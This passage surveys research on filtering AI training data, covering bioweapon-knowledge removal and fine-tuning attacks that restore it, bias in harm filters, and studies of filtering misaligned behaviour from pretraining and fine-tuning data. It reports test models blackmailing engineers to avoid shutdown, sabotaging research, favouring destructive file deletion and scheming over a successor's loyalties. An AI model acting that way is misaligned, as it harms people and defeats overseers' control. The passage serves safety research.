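A safety filter removes content on purpose, for example so that a model never learns how to build a biological weapon. Most of the losses in the earlier cases were side effects.

Instead of filtering, developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions or try to make it "unlearn" the answers, but much of the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to bring the knowledge back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that this usually takes several hundred training steps or fewer. If the model was never trained on the dangerous text, an attacker has to teach it the material from scratch.

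### A two-stage filter for biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text from DCLM. They wanted the models to score poorly on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself.

The filter's first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a Llama model had extracted from relevant research papers. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selected which of the remaining documents to remove. The pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

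The strictest version used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Another version used only the blocklist in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining.

| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Classifier added in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, choosing from four listed answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
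| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either form of WMDP-Bio, so the filtered models did little or no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answers. The first row leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

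The filter did little damage to general ability, but the higher average in the last column isn't good evidence that it helped. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason why removing biology papers would help with that.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant papers. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It quickly failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

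Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

The resistance also looks weaker when measured in dollars rather than training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is weaker for knowledge in published papers, which O'Brien and colleagues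 used for their own fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of their ability to predict viral proteins and kept nearly all their ability on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. In one filtered version of the largest model, retroviruses alone accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences.

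*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions on theoretical grounds that how quickly fine-tuning restores an ability depends on how the model's weights are arranged as well as on what information the filter removed.

### Anthropic's filters and more precise cuts

Anthropic published its own experiments in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

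$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

By the same measure, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* cut the part of the score above chance (25%) by 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, where the total score fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. This doesn't show which filter was better, because the models and questions differed and Anthropic's model had much less of this knowledge even without filtering.

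Chen and colleagues compared several ways of recognising dangerous documents. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on test documents written by language models, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. But when they added Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on dangerous questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. These results and Fang and colleagues' results with CLIP both suggest judging a filter by the model trained on the data it keeps.

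A filter can also remove part of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and hid individual medical words and phrases from the model. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also did less damage to the model's ability in biology, which they wanted to keep. Both methods worked better on larger models.

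*DETER* (2026) also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering suppresses knowledge less well if it starts late in training.

Any filter depends on its labels, and a model can still learn some biology from a document that nobody has labelled as biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that is less affected by such labelling mistakes than filtering is. It confines the unwanted knowledge to part of the network during training, so that developers can remove that part later. Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods can also produce two models, one without the knowledge and one that keeps it for trusted users.

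### Most of what a good filter removes can be harmless

Suppose that one document in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful documents but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. In a pool of a million documents, the result is:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Removed | 950 | 19,980 |
| Kept | 50 | 979,020 |

About 95% of the removed documents (19,980 of 20,930) are harmless. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% to bring that share down to half.

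A second stage reduces the number of harmless documents removed. If it confirms 90% of the harmful documents flagged and only 5% of the harmless ones, the filter removes 855 harmful and 999 harmless documents, but another 95 harmful documents stay in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues faced this trade-off when they decided whether to use their classifier.

Their figures suggest that real filters can have a similar problem. The blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, and 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. But more than a third of the documents in that set were on target, a far larger share than on the web. When the team added the classifier and removed only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be on target, the share removed from pretraining fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By the classifier's ratings, roughly eight in nine of the documents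 the blocklist alone removed were harmless.

Losing 2% of harmless text to false alarms matters more than losing the same amount at random, because the false alarms fall more heavily on some subjects. The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and the name of an HIV drug. A page is flagged only if it contains two listed terms, so a leaflet for HIV patients is much more likely to be flagged than a football report. A model could lose a lot of useful health information this way without doing noticeably worse on LAMBADA.

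Filters for offensive text have a similar problem with text about people, as C4's list of banned words showed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran five harm filters on English web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the West.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
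|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Within each region, the filters removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men in every case but one, which was a tie. Some of these removals were probably correct by the filters' own standards, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women. Others clearly weren't, since "married to" was one of the five phrases that triggered the Hatebase list most often. The study didn't count how many removals were mistakes, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from false alarms.

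The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, so the choice of filter also affects which harmless text is lost. Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because one trained to favour text like Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. This is another reason to doubt the decision to skip Apertus's toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu.

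Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only vaguely. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

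### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Some researchers want to filter out certain text about AI. Fiction and AI safety papers on the web often describe machines that lie, seek power or refuse to be switched off. A model that has learned to predict such text might behave the same way when someone tells it that it is an AI. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) set out this hypothesis and called for experiments. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later added that people should intervene in AI training rather than stop discussing the risks.

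*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reported the first controlled test, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The baseline started from the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, covering general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The other two models were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

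The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but the team wrote none for the second set.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
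|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The evidence that stories about bad AI do harm is weaker, since they raised the rate of misbehaviour by six points on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%, and a score of 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so we can't attribute all of its benefit to removing stories about bad AI.

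The model trained on good examples kept its advantage after further training as an assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model if its earlier training data portrayed it clearly. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points, depending on when the team added them. The team trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

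A larger experiment was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same aligned or misaligned documents, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat tests, the two kinds of document made little consistent difference, and on one of them the misaligned documents gave the better result. On tests where the model acted as an agent, both kinds of model scored about the same on average as a model trained on neither. The experiment tested only the effect of adding documents, since OpenAI didn't filter any out.

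### What AI safety research would lose

Raemon, a commenter, objected to TurnTrout's proposal because a model that knows nothing about AI misbehaviour would be less useful to people trying to prevent it. One of the main things Raemon wants from a slightly superhuman AI is help making much more powerful systems safe, which requires knowing how they can fail. Raemon also expects a sufficiently capable model to rediscover deception by itself.

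TurnTrout replied that the aim is to avoid making models more deceptive, not to keep deception a secret. Training on text that says AIs deceive could strengthen a model's tendency to deceive, and a model that learns about deception later, from a prompt, may pick up less of that tendency. This is plausible but so far mostly a guess. If it is right, safety researchers could give a filtered model the papers it needs when they use it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, where a company could let trusted users connect its model to a restricted database.

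Filtering might also make models misbehave out of ignorance. A reader of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed on the forum LessWrong that removing discussion of AI would make models better behaved at first but worse behaved in some ways, because an action may not mean the same thing to a model as it does to people. For example, a model that has never read about AIs escaping oversight might delete a log file to save space, without having learned why that would alarm people.

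The case for filtering is stronger for detailed instructions than for stories. Chen and colleagues propose removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage. Tice and colleagues give the example of text that explains how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Removing these documents would deprive a model of specific knowledge, as the biology filters do. However, researchers who work on monitoring would need that knowledge too.

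### Knowledge is easier to remove than a tendency

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their success with biology extends to behaviour. They cite two earlier projects, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on data filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. They explain that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so a filter can remove most of the sources, whereas models can pick up a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, from almost anywhere.

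A filter for stories about AI, for example, would miss some of the text that can influence a model's statements about self-preservation. In the discussion of TurnTrout's post, Bronson Schoen looked at an earlier analysis of which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather stay switched on. The top passage was about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was about an exhausted man facing a snake. The filter would remove only the first, and no developer could remove every story in which someone wants to stay alive.

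Removing knowledge doesn't always make good behaviour harder to teach. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. To refuse, a model only has to recognise that a question is about medicine, which takes much less knowledge than answering it.

The biology results therefore give little support to claims about shaping a model's values. The best direct evidence is the drop from 45% to 31% in Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which comes from forced choices between two written answers. A stronger test would be to filter out text about AI, put the model through modern reasoning training, and observe how it behaves as an agent with real tools.

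## Filtering unwanted behaviour out of assistant training examples

In two studies from 2026, researchers removed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples that showed unwanted habits, retrained the model and found that most of the habits remained. This happened even though SFT data looks easier to filter for bad behaviour than pretraining data. There are far fewer examples, and each one shows an assistant responding to somebody, so a language model can read them all and flag responses that show an unwanted habit.

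Google DeepMind, which ran one of the studies, had a particular reason to try filtering SFT data. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by its language model interpretability team, compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had gone through pretraining and SFT but not reinforcement learning. The scores were very similar on tests of alignment, safety and cheating at programming tasks. If Gemini's unwanted behaviour comes mostly from pretraining and SFT, cleaning the SFT data is an obvious remedy.

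### One set of prompts, several teachers

In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team published *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which examines three traits that Gemini had after SFT and other models lacked. The first is negative emotion, which Gemini expresses when testers repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. The second is date confusion, in which Gemini expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when summarising documents dated 2026. The third is blackmail, in a contrived test where a model can threaten an engineer to avoid being shut down.

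The team took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used them to fine-tune the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash in several runs that differed only in the responses. Two other open models had written the original responses, which made up one set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote each of the other sets.

The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses kept both date confusion and blackmail. The student trained on OLMo's responses did not, and students trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses had similar results. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same each time, the responses must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it. The team did not investigate why.

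The students' scores moved in the same direction as their teachers' but didn't match them. Teachers showed more confusion about dates than their students and were less likely to blackmail.

### Replacing responses works where deleting them fails

The team then used a grading model to find the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date, and trained new students on four versions of the data.

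| Date prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Present |
| Deleted | OLMo's responses | Absent |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present |

The last two rows matter most to a developer whose teacher model is flawed. Replacing the teacher's responses on 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting those prompts barely changed it. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts (5%) where either response involved role-play.

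A poor filter is an unlikely explanation. The team deleted every prompt where the grader detected a date in either response, even when nobody had expressed confusion, so the filter removed more prompts than one targeting only the trait itself would have.

The trait also didn't depend simply on how much of the data Gemini had written. If it did, replacing a fraction $f$ of Gemini's responses would give a score of

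$$s(f)=(1-f)\,s_{\text{Gemini}}+f\,s_{\text{OLMo}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student doubts the date in 50% of its answers after training on Gemini's responses and in none after training on OLMo's. If the effect were proportional to the share of responses replaced, replacing 7.34% of Gemini's responses with OLMo's would lower the rate only to about 46%. When the team replaced responses at random, date confusion changed smoothly with the share replaced, but replacing the date responses had a far larger effect.

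The student probably learns from examples about dates if it has any, and otherwise falls back on habits in the rest of its data. DeepMind's team describes this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. The result can't be explained by adding up small effects from each response either. If those effects were equally strong, replacing a response with an opposite one would have about twice the effect of deleting it, but replacement had much more than twice the effect.

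The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it is generally ready to play roles and treats the test as a drama. Many parts of its data seem to carry this tendency. Blackmail increased when an otherwise all-OLMo dataset used Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, chosen because one of the two responses was a refusal. The student trained on OLMo data was slightly less likely to notice the chance to blackmail, but it was also the least likely to take that chance once it had noticed, so its better behaviour wasn't only a failure to understand the situation.

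The team calls these results preliminary, but the results suggest replacing a bad response with a good one where possible. That requires a teacher without the unwanted trait, and the new teacher's responses may carry its other traits into the training data.

### Removing a quarter of the data

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested filtering more directly, on OLMo 3 itself. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, supervised the project, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Rosser and Lee took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after midtraining, before any SFT, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its official SFT data.

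They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after this training. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each one, they scored all 25,000 examples by how much they seemed likely to contribute to it. They used four kinds of method:

- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and graded it.
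- A probe looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates responses with the behaviour from responses without it.
- An activation method compared how training had changed the model's internal activity on each example with how it had changed on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- A gradient method called EK-FAC estimated how much each example had influenced the model's answers.

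They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. The random comparison is essential because a model trained on less SFT data is a less complete assistant and may show every assistant habit less often.

For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only 50 examples (about 0.2%) paired "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", but removing 2,500 examples chosen for their apparent influence did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid. Filtering with the probe did seem to reduce references to ethical theories, but the model trained on the filtered data had hardly become an assistant and scored like the untrained model on everything else.

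Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest clearly reduced it. It also didn't appear in a model trained only on coding problems, but did once Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to that model's data. The other habits appeared after training on coding problems alone, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker. A filter seems unlikely to find the examples responsible for a liberal lean when training on programming exercises alone can produce it.

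### The filters could find bad data

To test whether the methods were bad at finding the right examples, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew which examples should be removed. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example starts misbehaving on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

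| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The filter clearly worked, even though the judge missed 163 bad examples. None of the 800 answers tested from the retrained model were misaligned, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

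EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method but had less effect, so which examples a filter catches matters as well as how many. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a possible reason. It compared attribution methods and found that traditional influence functions, the family EK-FAC belongs to, often pick out examples that share only incidental words with the test question, such as tax terms.

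This control rules out a general failure of the judge, but it was an easy test. Half the data was bad, all of it concerned money, and the behaviour was absent without the bad data. It is much harder to find an example that makes a model slightly more likely to validate feelings.

The judge's instructions may have made filtering even harder. For validating feelings, the prompt asked the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and compliance. A judge following this prompt could rank a submissive answer about spreadsheets above a kind answer to someone in distress. This weakens the evidence from the judge but not from the probe, which learned from sample responses with and without the behaviour. The probe also failed to beat random removal.

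### Where the habits come from

Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT mostly brings out habits the model already has. This fits the more general proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, coding examples might be enough to select a helpful, even-handed character who also tends to use bold type, and removing the examples of bold type would not select a different character.

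Some of Rosser and Lee's tests support this. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour and matched it on some. SFT had apparently made the model a more reliable assistant without changing those habits much. The two models still differed in refusal, validating feelings and bold type. But validating feelings also resisted filtering, so filtering can't necessarily remove a habit just because SFT introduced it.

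Rosser and Lee's filtering may have failed partly because the model had already learned, during midtraining, from examples similar to those they removed from the SFT data. O'Brien, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, commented that much of OLMo's midtraining data seems to resemble its final SFT data. Rosser and Lee also note that midtraining included Tulu-3, a dataset reused in the SFT set.

To test this, they started again from OLMo 3 before midtraining and trained it for four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data. The overlap between stages probably explains some of the original result, but the improvement was smaller than they would have expected if the overlap explained all of it.

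Rosser and Lee's work has no bearing on pretraining, as one of them agreed after a reader called their post's title mildly misleading. This limit matters because removing biology papers from pretraining data did keep a model ignorant of their contents. The experiment also used a small sample and a form of training that takes little compute. Its fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official OLMo 3, so it only roughly represents a finished assistant.

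The most striking result is disputed. Rosser and Lee report that stripping the bold markers from their training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. Another reader, in a quick replication done with Claude's help, found that removing bold from the right examples did help. This reader says the original test changed only the coding examples. The reader also found that the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original test. The replication used different questions and may contain errors, so the bold result shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats it carefully.

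Several of DeepMind's seven hypotheses now look less likely for date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining can't have fixed these two traits, because OLMo's responses removed them. The prompts weren't the cause either, because they stayed the same. The teacher and student had different starting weights, which counts against subliminal learning in its strict form. Gemini's three traits also responded differently to the same changes, so the idea of a single "Gemini character" that a student either adopts or doesn't is too simple.

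That leaves two main explanations. The remaining responses may contain mild versions of the trait that no filter flags, or they may together suggest a character who would have it. A sharper judge could in principle find the mild versions, but a judge that reads one example at a time can't detect a character suggested by thousands of examples together. One author of Rosser and Lee's work favours the first explanation for a related case, in which a model picks up a fondness for Catholicism from filtered data, and suspects that a real expert on Catholicism could see a slight bias in every document. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which traits like this survived a paraphrase of the entire dataset. This fits a bias in the meaning better than one in the exact wording, but a shared character could survive paraphrasing too.

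### When removing examples does work

Filtering was much more effective in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault in OLMo 2. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training (DPO) on pairs of accepted and rejected responses, it often complied when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

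They looked for the pairs responsible by comparing directions in the model's internal activity. For 150 harmful requests, they subtracted the activity for the SFT model's refusal from the activity for the DPO model's compliance, and averaged the differences into a vector $v$. Each training pair then received the score

$$\text{score}=\cos\big(v,\;h_{\text{accepted}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $h$ is the average activity while the SFT model processes a response. This is the same cosine as in CLIP filtering, used here to compare two changes. A high score means that training on the pair should push the model in the direction of the fault. In one of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the accepted response was the poem.

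The full dataset had 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri tried three ways of changing it and retrained the model each time.

| Change to the data | Harmful responses left, per 100 before | Side effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-scoring pairs | 37 | None on three other tests |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 22 | Slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote it | 16 | No loss in mathematics |

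Swapping worked better than removing, as replacing did in DeepMind's study, but here removal alone achieved most of the improvement. This is probably because OLMo 2 already refused these requests before DPO, so removing the pairs that taught it to comply largely left the refusals in place. When DeepMind deleted Gemini's date responses, the student had no existing good behaviour to preserve, and it learned the bad behaviour from the rest of the data.

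Refusal was also the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter. It may be unusually easy to remove because it appears openly in particular examples and seldom in ordinary ones. Goodfire's success is therefore good evidence about filtering refusals, but weaker evidence about filtering traits like tone or political leaning.

The probe cost about $30 to run over the dataset, against about $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. It gave the best result when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when the team removed the smallest number of pairs tested. A probe also has to start from a known fault. In a later project, *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire says it can predict which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen before anyone trains on it. That would help find faults nobody has thought to look for.

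### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic found that filtering had limits when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which made the unethical choice 22% of the time across three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and used a language model to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. Training on about 10,000 of these only lowered the rate of unwanted behaviour to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in its reinforcement learning worked even less well.

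They then generated responses with added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and avoid deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts also behaved properly, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons, whereas in the earlier transcripts it had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned choices |
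|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Correct behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct behaviour, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million tokens | 19% |

Every transcript in the first filtered set was correct by the judge's standard, so better filtering by that standard could not have closed the gap between 15% and 3%. The gap may be partly due to Claude having written those transcripts without special instructions. They showed responses it was already likely to give, so it had little to learn from them.

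The advice dataset is more surprising because the assistant in it faces no temptation. A user describes a problem that they could solve by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. Most of the benefit came from the last step of data production. In that step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Claude had to write better responses because choosing among the existing ones wasn't enough.

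The advice data also gives better evidence that the model's behaviour has really improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on near copies of a test can stop a model from failing it without doing much to reduce misbehaviour elsewhere. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment than the one trained on near copies.

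Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, none of which were written to target the test scenarios. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in separate experiments the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. These results are more encouraging than those of OpenAI's experiment, in which documents about aligned AI made little difference to how models acted as agents. The documents, the models and the later training all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the contrast.

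Training on good examples doesn't protect a model against all later training. O'Brien reports that in Tice and colleagues' project, pretraining on stories of aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the model on risky advice. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They also don't fully understand why the methods work, and most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

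### What correct judgements can miss

A curator can judge every example correctly and still misjudge the dataset's effect. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher was an agent that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting files. A keyword filter removed destructive actions from the training examples the teacher produced. A language model auditor then checked the remaining 1,200 examples and found one that the filter had missed. The auditor seems to have been competent, since it had caught all five destructive examples in a trial. Students trained on the audited data still picked up the preference, at an average rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% for students trained on the data before the audit.

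A trait can also survive in details that no reviewer would think to object to. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), researchers made nearly all the numbers in a teacher's answers follow a fixed schedule, so the teacher could choose only the commas, the spacing, the list length and where to stop. The students still differed depending on their teacher. A reviewer would find no single bad example, as with the owl-loving curators who chose between copies of a photograph.

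Removing the offending words has similar limits. In experiments described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted traits in a small part of a model's training data and then tried to cancel them. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits than methods that change the training process, such as adjusting the reward.

Checking examples one by one also doesn't show how a model will behave once an example is removed. Goodfire's model went back to refusing, while DeepMind's showed its teacher's other habits instead. In these studies, the only way to find out was to retrain the model and test it, preferably alongside one trained with the same number of examples removed at random. A single retraining run may not be enough. In the agent experiment, one student's destructive actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that one missed example was removed, a rise the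 researchers attribute to chance variation between runs.

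## What happens when curation is repeated over model generations

Each case so far involves one curator and one successor, but the successor can also curate data for the next model. For example, Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3. A second round of curation could catch what the first missed or add to its bias. Young (2025) cites the Llama example in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* and argues that developers should try repeated curation deliberately.

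### Filtering until nothing more comes out

In Young's proposal, a developer trains a model on a filtered corpus, uses that model to filter the corpus again, trains a new model on what remains, and repeats. Each pass can only remove documents, so every corpus $C$ contains the next one:

$$C_0\supseteq C_1\supseteq C_2\supseteq\cdots$$

A finite corpus can't shrink forever, so at some point a filtering pass removes nothing. Young calls the remaining corpus self-consistent, because a model trained on it would keep every document when filtering it.

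This proves that the process stops, but puts few limits on the corpus it stops at. An empty corpus is self-consistent, and so is a collection of propaganda if a model trained on it has learned to classify propaganda as acceptable. Two developers who start with different filters could end up with very different self-consistent corpora. Young accepts that self-consistency is not alignment, and that the filters may get worse during the process.

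Young also calculates that if each pass catches a share $p$ of the bad documents still present, a share of $(1-p)^n$ remains after $n$ passes. This requires a stronger assumption than the convergence argument does, because each model must catch as large a share of the bad documents earlier models missed as the first model caught of the original ones. Young did not test this experimentally.

### A shared blind spot

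Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents and the first filter misses 200 of them. These numbers are only an illustration. If misses are independent, each later pass also misses 20% of whatever is left. Alternatively, 100 of the documents may lie in a blind spot that all the models share, while each pass misses one in nine of the others. The number left after $n$ passes is then

$$100+900\left(\tfrac19\right)^n$$

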